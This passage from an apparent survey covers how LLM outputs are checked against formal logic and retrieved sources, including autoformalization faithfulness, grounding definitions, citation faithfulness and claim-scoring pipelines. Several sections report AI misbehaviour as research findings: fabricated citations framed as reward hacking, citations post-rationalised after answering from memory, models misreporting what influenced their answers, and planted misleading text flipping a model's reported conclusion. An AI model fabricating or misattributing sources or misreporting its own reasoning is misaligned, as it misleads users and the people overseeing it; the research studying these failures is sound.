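In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in mathematics by having language models translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. They counted a translation as faithful if the code compiled and two language models each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original. Their own agent, which used GPT-5.2 and could revise its code after reading Lean's error messages, produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements but faithful translations for only 57.7%. Human reviewers examined the 67 translations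 that compiled but failed the faithfulness test, and a majority of the reviewers confirmed that 54 were real mismatches. The error messages accounted for most of the agent's improvement in producing code that compiled, but nearly half of that improvement consisted of translations that failed the faithfulness test.

Newer models do far better. When each model had one attempt per statement, GPT-5.2 as the judge accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra, 83% of those by Claude Opus 5.5 and 21% of its own. Zhang and colleagues had stronger models review the 54 rejected translations, and the reviewers found only 4 translation errors. Most of the other rejections were mistakes by the judge. Claude Opus 5.5 was both a reviewer and a translator, but the review procedure had matched human verdicts well on earlier cases.

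A textbook theorem is relatively easy to translate because it needs little surrounding text. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) tested eight models on statements whose meaning depends on earlier material and on conventions that mathematicians leave unstated. The models had to match each phrase with its formal counterpart and find defects in the translation. GPT-6 Astra did best, with an F1 score of 47.8%, but when a translation had two or more defects, it found all of them only 4.5% of the time. So a model that translates well may still be poor at finding defects in translations, and systems like VeriCoT need both skills.

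Testing a formula on examples exposes formulas that are false but misses those that are true without being the intended statement, as *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) points out. "A group of ten or more never pays more than full price" is true of the museum, but it isn't enough to work out the figure of 108 euros. The system in *SymDiag* (2026) instead translates each step twice, independently, to separate mistakes in the reasoning from mistakes in the translation. If the two versions differ in meaning, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, since language models tend to make the same mistakes.

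*Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the solver to filter out bad translations. For each logic puzzle, a model drafts 20 plans in English and turns each into a program. The solver then tests every answer option against each program. Each puzzle has exactly one right answer, so the method discards any program that allows no option or more than one. If the model leaves out a condition, for instance, the program often allows several options. The remaining programs vote on the answer.

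On AR-LSAT, a collection of puzzles from the American law school admission test, discarding such programs raised GPT-4's accuracy from 45.1% to 78.4%. But when at least one program survived, the vote was still wrong about one time in seven. Some of those cases may be errors in the answer key, since Ni and colleagues found faults in it. The stronger model Kimi K2.5 did not benefit, scoring 95.4% with the method and 95.7% by reasoning in words. The filter also requires questions that are guaranteed to have exactly one right option, and questions to a chatbot seldom are.

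### Premises that nobody wrote down

When Feng and colleagues turned off the search for premises, the pass rate fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA, because hardly any argument was complete as written. A checker that does not add missing premises will therefore reject nearly all arguments, including most good ones.

Filling gaps has the opposite danger. Any step that doesn't contradict the listed premises will follow once the right premise is added, and the step itself can always be that premise. In Charlie's first step, the model added the step itself as a premise, which was legitimate because the question contained the same information. Z3 cannot distinguish this from a model assuming what it is supposed to prove, because it only checks whether a premise is consistent with the others, and false premises often are.

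The judge therefore has to decide. In VeriCoT's tests, it accepted 93.0% of the common-sense premises on BioASQ and 90.5% on ProofWriter, but only 83.9% on the tax questions. Common sense may be less reliable there because tax law often defines ordinary words in its own way. These percentages reflect the judgments of the judge, which is itself a language model.

In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) train small language models to write programs for Z3, and they accept a refutation as proof only if the premises are consistent with one another. Consistent premises can still omit a necessary condition, and Ganguly and colleagues warn that the solver may then return a valid result for a different problem from the one posed.

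The training data came from many sampled attempts by a "teacher" model. An attempt was kept if it reached the right answer with a program that ran, encoded the question and was not trivial. The small models learned first to imitate the kept attempts and then to prefer them to weaker ones. Across 37 test sets, the smallest model's accuracy per attempt rose from 85.6% to 97.0%. The share of problems it solved in all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 91.7%.

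In a separate experiment on five hard test sets, the researchers stopped requiring that the training programs encode the question and be non-trivial. Accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 58.3%. The requirement may have excluded few examples. Final answers may also be weak evidence of where the premises came from, which would make accuracy a poor way to detect invented ones.

### From the solver's verdict to the reply

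Even a correct verdict from the solver is easy to misunderstand. In a refutation test, "unsatisfiable" means that the claim follows, and "satisfiable" means that it does not. Many systems use a language model to turn this output into a sentence for the user.

Huang and Deng (2026) point out in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* that no certificate covers this last stage. A solver can supply evidence for its verdict that another program can check, but that evidence covers the formula, not the sentence the user reads. They gave five open models of 8 to 20 billion parameters correct verdicts on small formulas. With neutral prompts, four models always reported the right conclusion, while Llama 3.1 reversed it in 4 of 240 cases. Reversals became common when the material the model read contained planted misleading text.

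Errors under ordinary conditions therefore seem rare, even in small models, and Huang and Deng did not test the leading ones. Such errors are also easy to prevent, because an ordinary program can print a fixed sentence for each verdict, such as "The conclusion follows from the stated premises", without a language model. This works wherever the verdict alone determines the answer. If the user also wants an explanation, a model still has to write it, and the certificate does not cover that explanation.

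### Two formulas around one sentence

Since nobody can guarantee that a formula means exactly what a statement means, *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) proposes two weaker requirements. A formula is *sufficient* for a statement if the statement is true whenever the formula is, and *necessary* if the formula is true whenever the statement is. A company that enforces a rule needs a sufficient formula, so that everything it lets through complies with the rule. A customer who relies on the rule needs a necessary formula, so that they don't count on more than the rule guarantees.

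Their example is the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated". A language model proposes four readings:

| Reading | What every request must do |
|---|---|
| TLS and token | Use mutual TLS, in which client and server show each other certificates, and carry a signed token for payments |
| TLS and address | Use mutual TLS and come from an approved network address |
| TLS | Use mutual TLS |
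| Credential | Carry any valid credential, such as a key, token or certificate |

A solver sorts the readings by strength into an entailment graph, with arrows from stronger formulas to weaker ones. Each of the first two readings entails "TLS", which entails "Credential". Even this ordering needs the unstated premise that the certificate used in mutual TLS counts as a valid credential.

To find the weakest sufficient formula, a search starts from the strongest readings and moves along the arrows. Suppose that it has reached a sufficient formula *u* and is considering a weaker one, *v*. Every situation that *v* allows is either one that *u* already allowed or one in which *v* is true and *u* is false. So *v* is sufficient exactly when

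(*v* and not *u*), together with the context, entails the statement.

A language model answers this question, because the statement is still in English. The model only has to judge the difference between two formulas, such as whether the rule permits mutual TLS when some requests lack the token. A second search starts from the weakest formula and moves to stronger ones, checking whether the rule guarantees what each stronger formula adds. It ends at the strongest necessary formulas.

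If the service has to meet the card industry's security standard, which requires proof of authorization for payments, both searches end at "TLS and token", so the rule has a single meaning in that context. If the service instead needs at least two independent layers of authentication, the downward search ends at two formulas, "TLS and token" and "TLS and address", and the upward search ends at "TLS". The difference between these results shows what to ask the rule's author, namely whether some other second layer would also be acceptable.

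The upward search in the two-layer example also reaches "TLS" only on the questionable assumption that two layers of authentication always include mutual TLS. Acar and Goldweber count the token and the approved address as layers too, and a service could combine those two without mutual TLS. The rule therefore doesn't guarantee mutual TLS to a customer who relies on it. The model has in effect added a plausible premise that the rule doesn't support, and the solver can't detect this.

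Only a wrongly accepted move to a weaker formula can let a violation through. If the model wrongly rejects such a move, the search stops early and returns a rule that is stricter than necessary.

Acar and Goldweber tested the method on 64 safety rules for Amazon's cloud services. An expert established what each rule required by deploying configurations that complied with it and others that broke it. For 44 rules, all the candidate formulas were equivalent, so the table covers only the other 20. Majority voting picks the formula the model produced most often. In universal self-consistency, a model reads all the candidates and picks the most representative one. The last method queries the same model about each candidate separately, without the graph.

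| Method | Matches the expert | Safe but stricter | Unsafe | No formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal self-consistency | 10 | 8 | 2 (10%) | 0 |
| Majority voting | 8 | 7 | 5 (25%) | 0 |
| Same model, no graph | 6 | 3 | 5 (25%) | 6 |

One of the rules requires logging for all "methods", or types of request, in a component called an API Gateway stage. Of the ten candidate formulas, the largest group of equivalent ones had four members, which accepted a stage with no methods because "every method has logging" is trivially true when there are none. A group of three required at least one method. Majority voting chose the lenient version, but on Amazon's cloud a stage without logging breaks the rule. The graph search began at the strict version and stayed there, because the model generated no reason to treat an empty stage as compliant.

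The researchers then ran the method on a larger set of 152 statements, including altered versions of the original rules. A language model flagged 13 of the chosen formulas as suspect, which the researchers inspected by hand. In three cases, the model had wrongly accepted a move, and the chosen formula was too weak. In the other ten, no candidate was strong enough, but the program returned one anyway because it assumes without checking that the strongest candidates are sufficient.

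Acar and Goldweber count those ten as abstentions and report that the method was safe in at least 149 of the 152 cases. But nobody inspected the formulas that the model had not flagged, so the method failed in at least three cases and was safe in at most 149. Without the manual inspection, a user would have received at least 13 inadequate formulas.

The solver orders the formulas and computes the exact difference between each pair. A language model still writes the candidates, describes the context and decides every question that involves the English rule. In these experiments Claude Opus 4.6 did all of that and also flagged the suspect results, so a single misreading could affect every stage. If all the candidates share a mistake, as they might have in some of the 44 cases without a choice, the graph contains no correct formula.

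To estimate how often the model wrongly accepts a move, the researchers replaced the English rules with the expert's formulas and had a solver recheck 30 accepted moves. The solver confirmed 22 and refuted one. It could not decide the other seven because the facts it needed were written only in English.

Ganguly and colleagues write that "no automatic check can certify meaning preservation". One reason they give is that comparing two formulas can be very hard or even impossible for a program. A more basic obstacle is that a solver, however fast, can compare a formula with a sentence only after someone has translated the sentence into logic.

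## What it means for an answer to be grounded in its sources

Most systems that compare an answer with documents skip the translation into logic. A person or a language model reads the source and the claim and judges whether one supports the other. That judgment depends on what counts as support, and researchers work with at least four definitions:

1. Strict entailment: the context logically entails the claim.
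2. The "according to" test: a reader would accept the sentence "According to this source, …" with the claim filled in.
3. Support with common knowledge: the claim follows from the context together with things that most readers know.
4. Non-contradiction: nothing in the context conflicts with the claim.

The museum's 2023 leaflet supports an adult price of 12 euros under any of these definitions. The claim about the rooftop café meets only the non-contradiction definition, because the leaflet doesn't mention a café.

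### Attributable to Identified Sources

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) turns the "according to" test into a definition called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). In the paper's running example, a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album, and the system names *Wonderwall Music*, from November 1968. The user then asks how old he was at the time, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old".

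Nobody can check that reply by itself, because "he" could be anyone and a person is 25 for only one year. An annotator therefore has to restate it as a sentence that stands alone: George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out. Rashkin and colleagues use the linguistic term "explicature" for this restatement. Let *s* be the system's sentence, *c* the conversation so far together with the current time, and *E*(*c*, *s*) the restatement. The sentence is attributable if:

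1. the system supplies *P*, one or more passages from some collection of documents;
2. a reader can understand *s* in the light of *c*;
3. *E*(*c*, *s*) is a statement that stands alone, and not, for example, a question;
4. a "generic hearer" would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *E*(*c*, *s*)".

A paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date is enough to ground an answer about his age at the release, even if it doesn't state his age, because the hearer can subtract one date from the other.

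The annotators' instructions are otherwise strict. If a source gives 1904 as the year the New York subway opened and the answer is "late 1904", the answer fails. An answer also fails if its wording is misleading or context is missing. Annotators should consider whether the source's author would agree with the interpretation, a rule from the ethics handbook of the American broadcaster NPR. They must ignore whether the source is correct, so an outdated leaflet supports 108 euros as well as a current one would.

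In a trial, annotators first judged whether they could understand each output with the source hidden, since people who can see the source tend to use it to fill gaps. Small language models trained to answer from a supplied document passed the grounding check in 87 to 88% of the understandable cases, while models that answered without seeing the document passed in 22 to 25%. A working measure should show this kind of difference. On news articles, a program that summarized by copying sentences scored 99%, but the news sites' published highlights scored 54%. A low score therefore does not prove that the writing is poor, as the BBC summaries in the study by Maynez and colleagues also showed.

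### Five hard cases

Some common claims count as grounded under one definition but not another. The first case below comes from Rashkin and colleagues, and the others concern the museum.

| Context | Claim | Strict entailment | "According to" | With common knowledge | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Fellowship of the Ring* runs 178 minutes, *The Two Towers* 179 and *The Return of the King* 201 | The *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs 558 minutes | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
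| The museum owns 1,960 paintings | The museum owns 2,000 paintings | No | Disputed | Yes, as a round number | No |
| Children enter free on Sundays | Children enter free | No | No | No | Yes |
| The leaflet gives an adult price of 12 euros, the current price list 14 | An adult ticket costs 12 euros | Yes | Only if the system cites the leaflet alone | No | No |
| A leaflet that doesn't mention a café | The museum has no café | No | No | Perhaps | Yes |

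The films' running times add up to 558 minutes, but the claim also needs the premise that these three films make up the trilogy. Someone who has never heard of the trilogy can't supply that premise. Rashkin and colleagues list the case as difficult because background knowledge varies from person to person.

Letting a checker use common knowledge solves this problem but leaves the limits of common knowledge undefined. A checker that can use the Eiffel Tower's location would count the passage in Tay's example as support for the claim that the tower stands in Paris. The more outside knowledge the checker may use, the less the source contributes, until a claim counts as grounded simply because it is true.

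In the paintings example, 2,000 strictly contradicts 1,960. Most people would accept it as a round number, and nearly everyone would accept "about 2,000". Under the AIS instructions, even a slight change of detail is a failure, but another test is whether the source's author would agree, and here the author probably would.

If a museum leaflet contains the words "children enter free on Sundays", a chatbot could quote only "children enter free", and a program that searched the leaflet for the quotation would find it. The claim is also consistent with the leaflet, since a museum that is free for children every day is free for them on Sundays. But readers would conclude that a child can enter free on a Tuesday, which the leaflet gives them no reason to believe. *HAD* (2025), a classification of errors by language models, treats omission as a separate fault from contradiction and unsupported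 additions. The omission category applies when the task calls for a complete and accurate account of the source.

When the documents give conflicting prices, strict entailment accepts any price, since the premises are inconsistent. Non-contradiction rejects both listed prices. The AIS verdict depends on which passages the system cites, so a system can pass by citing the leaflet and omitting the price list. A careful answer would attribute each price to its document and identify the newer one. Bang and colleagues describe a benchmark, FaithEval, that includes contexts in which different documents support different answers.

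The last case covers two claims that people easily confuse. Anyone can confirm the claim "The leaflet doesn't mention a café" by reading the whole leaflet, although no single passage supports it. But the leaflet makes the claim "The museum has no café" plausible only if we assume that it would have advertised a café if there were one. A RAG system usually gives the model only a few retrieved passages, which aren't enough to establish that the documents never mention something.

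These four definitions can't be neatly ranked from strict to loose. A reader can accept a rounded number that fails non-contradiction. The 12-euro price passes strict entailment, but only because the documents conflict. So a score under one definition can't be converted into a score under another.

### How the definition changes the score

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the choice affects a ranking of language models. Ten models each summarized the same 66 passages, and human annotators, most of them specialists, marked the errors in the 660 summaries. They labelled an error "unwanted" if it contradicted the passage or added something neither supported nor true, and "benign" if it went beyond the passage but agreed with world knowledge, common sense or sound reasoning. They labelled a case "questionable" if people could reasonably differ on it.

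| What counts as an error | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted only | 39% (1st) | 44% (2nd) | 49% (4th) |
| Unwanted or questionable | 52% (1st) | 54% (2nd) | 62% (5th) |
| Unwanted, questionable or benign | 66% (joint 2nd) | 62% (1st) | 84% (joint 7th) |

The rates are high because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops from fourth place to joint seventh because it often added background information that readers would accept. Whether that makes it a worse summarizer depends on if the user wanted only information from the passage.

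A single phrase in a checker's instructions can determine how directly a document must support a statement. One prompt in *FaithLens* (2025) allows statements that the document strongly implies but does not explicitly support. An AIS annotator must follow a stricter rule and make no assumptions beyond what the text conveys.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, found that researchers often apply a source-based definition when they mean to measure truth. Many benchmarks consist of questions with short reference answers. Let *R* be the reference answer. By the source-based criterion, a model's answer is a hallucination if it contains

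a claim *c* such that *R* ⊭ *c*.

By the truth-based criterion, it is one if it contains

a claim *c* such that *R* ⊨ not-*c*, or *c* is specific and false.

The criteria conflict when a model gives the right answer and adds a true detail, because a short reference answer seldom contains that detail.

To measure the effect, Valjakka and colleagues had three small models each answer 300 questions, and a person labeled all 900 answers for truth, using outside sources where necessary. Seven language models then judged the same answers. For most combinations of judge and answering model, the judge's verdicts moved closer to the human labels when its instructions were rewritten to have it assess truth instead of support. The researchers don't object to the source-based criterion for summaries or RAG, where users often want to know whether the sources support the output.

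### Three properties of a citation

A citation points the reader to a source, and it can fail in three ways. The source may not exist, it may exist but not support the statement, or it may support the statement even though the model never used it.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that newer models invent references less often but still do it. It hypothesizes that some training makes the problem worse by rewarding answers that look well supported, since an invented reference looks as good as a real one to an evaluator who doesn't look it up. When a RAG system cites numbered passages, a program can easily catch invented references by checking that each number belongs to a retrieved passage. It is harder to check whether the passage supports the statement, and a correct answer is weak evidence that it does.

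Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CiteVQA*, scored answers and their citations together. Their benchmark has 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents with an average length of about 41 pages. A model receives the pages as images. It must answer the question and give the coordinates of a box around each paragraph, table or figure that supports the answer. A second model marks the answer from 0 to 5 for correctness and the boxed evidence from 0 to 5 for relevance. Recall is the share of the crucial evidence that the boxes match closely enough. A response earns Strict Attributed Accuracy (SAA) if

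correctness ≥ 4, and either relevance ≥ 4 or recall ≥ 0.6.

The relevance option gives credit for evidence that supports the answer even if the benchmark's creators had not marked it as crucial.

| Model | Answer score | SAA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (best open model) | 72.3 | 22.5 |

The answer score is an average mark, rescaled to 100, while SAA is the percentage of responses that pass. GPT-5.4's 28-point gap is therefore not exactly the share of its correct answers with a wrong citation. Still, the top three models have almost equal answer scores but differ widely on SAA, so one can infer little about a model's citations from its answer score.

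Ma and colleagues found that only 1 to 5% of the failures came from models finding the right evidence but drawing the box around it imprecisely. Citations of the wrong page or the wrong element accounted for 35 to 52%, and most of the other failures were wrong answers. The researchers had removed every question that a large model could answer without the documents, so in many of the cases with wrong citations, the models had probably read the right passage and then cited a different one.

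Coordinates are still part of the problem. In *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) tested six open models on 719 of the questions. When the models gave coordinates, 82 to 97% of their correct answers lacked adequate evidence. When the models quoted their evidence word for word and a separate program located each quotation on the page, the rate fell to between 39 and 65%. Answer quality hardly changed. A model can evidently identify the sentence that supports its answer but be unable to give that sentence's coordinates. The experiment did not include GPT-5.4 or Gemini, so it doesn't show how much of their gap has the same cause.

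### Whether the model used the source

Even a citation of the right passage leaves open where the model got its answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, separate a citation's *correctness* from its *faithfulness*. Suppose a model has retrieved a set of documents *A* and cites document *a* for a statement *s*. The citation is faithful if

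1. *a* is in *A*;
2. *a* supports *s*;
3. *a* had a causal effect on *s*.

The first two conditions make a citation correct. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asks for the capital of Germany. Document 1 contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and document 2 contains praise for Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin". If it took the answer from document 1 and cites that document, the citation is faithful. If the answer came from its training and it cites document 1 because the document matches the answer, the citation is correct but not faithful. The paper calls this post-rationalization. If the answer came from training and the model cites document 2 because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is also post-rationalized, and it is incorrect.

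Comparing an answer with its source can't distinguish a faithful citation from a correct but post-rationalized one, because the two look identical. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the input or examine the model's internal computations.

### The 57% figure

Wallat and colleagues gave Command R+, a model designed for retrieval-augmented generation, questions from the Natural Questions collection with five retrieved passages each, and recorded its answers and citations. They then copied a short phrase from each answer, typically two to four tokens (words or parts of words), and added it to the end of another document. A bare phrase such as "Emperor penguin" does not support any claim, so if the model now cited the altered document for that phrase, the researchers took this as a sign of post-rationalization.

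The model cited the document containing the planted phrase in 12% of cases when that document was chosen at random, in 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and in 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it.

The paper's abstract gives this as "up to 57% of the citations", and later authors have repeated the figure without describing the experiment's conditions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) applies it to citations in current RAG systems generally. But the figure does not measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful, because it comes from one model, in the worst of three conditions, after the researchers had planted misleading text. The percentages also leave out the 30 to 37% of cases in which the phrase did not reappear in the new answer.

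Khan and Bhuyan (*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, 2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without any planted words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still available.

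When the researchers planted the words in a retrieved but uncited passage, the citation moved in 9 to 15% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia text and in 3% on a set about web pages. The control rate was zero, because removing the words restores the original input. For passages that the answer already cited elsewhere, counting any citation of the altered passage is misleading. That rate was 79 to 90% with the planted words but 100% in the control, because the researchers had selected passages that the model cited.

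Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct final answers. This training did not noticeably improve the citations. Two agents moved their citations about as often as the original model, and the third did so slightly more often on the web pages. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness: Rewarding Faithful Reasoning in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had found a related weakness in versions of two of these agents. On questions that require several documents, a judge model rated only 56 to 59% of their reasoning steps as making proper use of the information just retrieved.

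A moved citation is weaker evidence than the term "post-rationalization" suggests. The planted words are in the cited passage, so a model told to answer only from the passages may be following instructions, as Khan and Bhuyan point out. The move also doesn't show that the answer came from memory, because the model may have read about Ledger in the right article and then attached the wrong citation number.

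van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model, Llama 3.1 8B, for evidence on this last possibility. They ran it on the same question with a relevant and an irrelevant document, copied internal values from one run into the other, and measured how this changed the model's tendency to begin a citation. The tendency depended heavily on whether the name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer mattered less than they had expected. Choosing an answer and choosing a citation thus seem to be partly separate processes, at least in this small model on simple questions.

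Larger models can't reliably report what influenced them either. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven leading models questions that came with a user's suggested answer, and had each model state what its answer relied on. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was included, but in at most one of four attempts when it was left out. Nine models acknowledged influential suggestions in only 1 to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but it also reported relying on 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. Averaged over influential and non-influential suggestions, accuracy was between 50 and 66%, and guessing would give 50%. Training on examples of its own answers with and without the added information raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 49 to 86%. The study tested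 the leading models only on user suggestions, so their results may not carry over to retrieved documents.

### Does the cause matter to someone checking the claim?

Suppose a visitor opens the leaflet that a chatbot cited for a price and finds the price there. The leaflet supports the claim equally well whether the chatbot read it, remembered the price or guessed. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls a source corroborative if it supports a statement and contributive if it helped to produce the statement, and notes that corroboration would be the same if another model had written the statement. Historians and lawyers also often look for a reference after writing a sentence, and nobody rejects the reference for that reason.

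Wallat and colleagues reply that many readers can't do this check properly. A medical or legal source may be too long or too technical, so readers take the citation itself as a reason to trust the system. That trust is misplaced if the model answered from memory and then searched for a document that agreed. The search may also stop at the first match. A chatbot that has memorized the price of 12 euros could cite the old leaflet without using the new price list beside it, and a visitor who opened only the leaflet would find nothing wrong.

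Finding the passage that led a model to make a claim can also help when no passage supports the claim. *ContextCite* (2024), a method for finding the passages that influenced an answer, gives the example of a model that misreads a fact. A search for supporting text finds nothing, but a search for the cause leads to the sentence the model misread.

An argument from Zhou and colleagues partly favors the *unfaithful* citation. A model's agreement with a user's suggestion is additional evidence if the model would have given the same answer anyway, but not if it only repeated the suggestion. By the same reasoning, a remembered answer that a document happens to confirm may be supported by two sources, while a copied answer is supported by one. This holds only if the model didn't learn the answer from the same document or a copy of it, which a reader usually cannot find out.

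Support is enough for a reader who opens the source, understands it and has no reason to suspect that other documents disagree. The causal condition, that the answer depends on the source, matters more to people who rely on citations without opening them and to whoever runs the system. When a museum uploads a new price list, it needs its chatbot's answer to change, but a chatbot that answers from memory may keep quoting the old price.

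*The Deterministic Horizon* proposes a score for this kind of dependence. For a document *d* and a claim *c*, it is

Pr(*c* | *d* present) − Pr(*c* | *d* removed),

the drop in the probability that the model makes the claim when someone removes the document. A high score shows that the claim depends on the document. A low score is harder to interpret. If the leaflet and the museum's website both give a price of 12 euros, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged, and both would score close to zero even if the model had read the price in both.

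## How answers are checked against retrieved sources

Finding out whether a model used its source requires an experiment, but anyone can check whether the source supports the answer by reading both. Developers with thousands of answers to check automate this comparison. Most automated systems split an answer into claims, rewrite each claim so that it stands alone, select passages to compare it with, judge whether the passages support it, and combine the verdicts into a score. Choices made at each step can change the score, even when the answer and sources are the same.

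### Splitting the answer

Suppose the museum's chatbot has retrieved the 2023 leaflet and a page of opening hours, and cites its source after each statement. It replies: "An adult ticket costs 12 euros (leaflet), and groups of ten or more get 25% off (leaflet). So the twelve of you will pay 108 euros (leaflet, hours page). We are open until six (leaflet) and have a rooftop café (hours page)." The closing time is in fact on the hours page, and neither document mentions a café.

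| Claim, rewritten to stand alone | Cited source | Do the two documents support it? | Does the cited source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult ticket to the museum costs 12 euros | Leaflet | Yes | Yes |
| The museum gives groups of ten or more 25% off | Leaflet | Yes | Yes |
| Twelve adults pay 108 euros for admission to the museum | Leaflet, hours page | Yes | Yes, the leaflet |
| The museum is open until 6 p.m. | Leaflet | Yes | No |
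| The museum has a rooftop café | Hours page | No | No |

The result depends on how finely the checker divides the text into claims. A checker that treats each sentence as one claim finds support for two of the three, or 67%, because the last sentence includes the unsupported detail about the café. A checker that uses the five smaller claims finds support for four of them, or 80%.

Developers also have to decide which statements to count. The benchmark HalluHard instructs models to cite a source for every factual statement, then extracts only claims with citations and leaves out statements of uncertainty. If the chatbot had mentioned the café without naming a source, the citation rule would have excluded that claim, and the share of claims that the documents support would have risen to 100%.

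Some answers are hard to check in pieces. A line of code may call a function that the same answer defines earlier, so a program that looks up only that line will wrongly report that the function doesn't exist. Fan and colleagues, who built HalluHard, therefore judge each coding answer as a whole.

### Rewriting the claims

A program must restate "the twelve of you will pay 108 euros" so that it makes sense without its context, as the annotators did in the study by Rashkin and colleagues.

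Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026), in *From Articles to Premises*, measured how much such rewriting helps a search program. They took the sentences that linked to a source from 13,106 articles on the American fact-checking site PolitiFact and had language models rewrite each one using the whole article as context. They then searched the sentences from all the articles for evidence about each claim that PolitiFact had examined. The rewritten sentences scored up to 30% higher than the originals on mean reciprocal rank, which averages a score for each search: 1 if the first relevant result is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on.

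Rewriting can also add information. In an example from the paper, "He took office in 2019" becomes "Volodymyr Zelenskyy took office as President of Ukraine in May 2019". The original doesn't contain the month, so a source that gives only the year would support the original and not the new version. The paper's test of a good rewrite doesn't penalize this. For an original sentence *s* and a rewrite *p*, the score is

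*E*(*p*, *s*) × (1 − *O*(*p*, *s*)),

where *E* is the probability, according to an entailment model, that the rewrite entails the original, and *O* is the share of the rewrite's words that already appear in the original. The second factor is there to stop a model from simply copying the sentence. The rewrite without "May" has ten words, four of them from the original, and would score 0.60 if *E* is 1. With "May" it has eleven words and scores 0.64.

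The risk is more serious when the rewriting model has read the source that the claim will be checked against. It might turn the chatbot's first claim into "An adult ticket cost 12 euros in 2023", which is true but is not what the chatbot claimed.

### Selecting passages and judging support

A checker can compare each claim with everything the system retrieved or only with the source the answer cites. Suppose a chatbot states a closing time that appears in one retrieved document, but cites a leaflet that doesn't include it. The claim passes the first comparison and fails the second. The first comparison is enough for a developer who wants to know whether the chatbot is making things up. The second shows whether a visitor who follows the citation will find the closing time there.

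Many checkers can read only a limited amount of text, so a program cuts long documents into pieces and keeps those that most resemble the claim. If the price is in one piece and the discount in another, the checker needs both to confirm the figure of 108 euros.

Checkers usually return a number between 0 and 1, and a developer chooses the cutoff above which a claim counts as supported. A higher cutoff lets fewer unsupported claims through but also rejects more supported ones.

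### Combining the verdicts

Let the answer contain the claims *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c*<sub>*n*</sub>. Write *s*(*D*, *c*) = 1 if the documents *D* support claim *c*, and 0 if they do not. The simplest score is the supported share:

[*s*(*D*, *c*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *s*(*D*, *c*<sub>*n*</sub>)] / *n*

Under the strict rule, the answer passes only if *s*(*D*, *c*<sub>*i*</sub>) = 1 for every claim, so one unsupported claim fails the whole answer.

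Two further measures concern the citations. Let *C*<sub>*i*</sub> be the sources that the answer cites for claim *c*<sub>*i*</sub>, with *s* = 0 if it cites none. Citation recall is the share of claims that their own citations support:

[*s*(*C*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *s*(*C*<sub>*n*</sub>, *c*<sub>*n*</sub>)] / *n*

Citation precision is the share of citations that do some work:

(citations that help to support their claim) / (all citations)

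| Measure | Museum answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supported share | 4 of 5 claims | 80% |
| Strict rule | The café has no support | Fail |
| Citation recall | 3 of 5 claims | 60% |
| Citation precision | 3 of 6 citations | 50% |

The three useless citations are the leaflet for the closing time, the hours page for the café, and the hours page for the 108 euros, a figure the leaflet supports on its own. All four results would be the same if the museum had never raised its prices.

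A measure of citation precision must allow for claims that depend on two sources at once. If one document gave the price and another the discount, neither would support 108 euros alone, and checking each citation separately would reject both. ALCE, a benchmark by Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), first checks whether a claim's citations support it together. If they do, ALCE accepts each citation that supports the claim alone or without which the others no longer support it.

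Long answers are more likely to fail the strict rule, which requires every claim to be supported. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the rest, an answer with five claims passes 77% of the time and one with twenty claims passes only 36% of the time. A checker's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If it wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, it will fail a fully supported answer with twenty claims 64% of the time. In Oumi's test of Google's AI Overviews, the linked pages supported 67% of individual claims but fully supported only 44% of the correct overviews.

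### The programs that judge support

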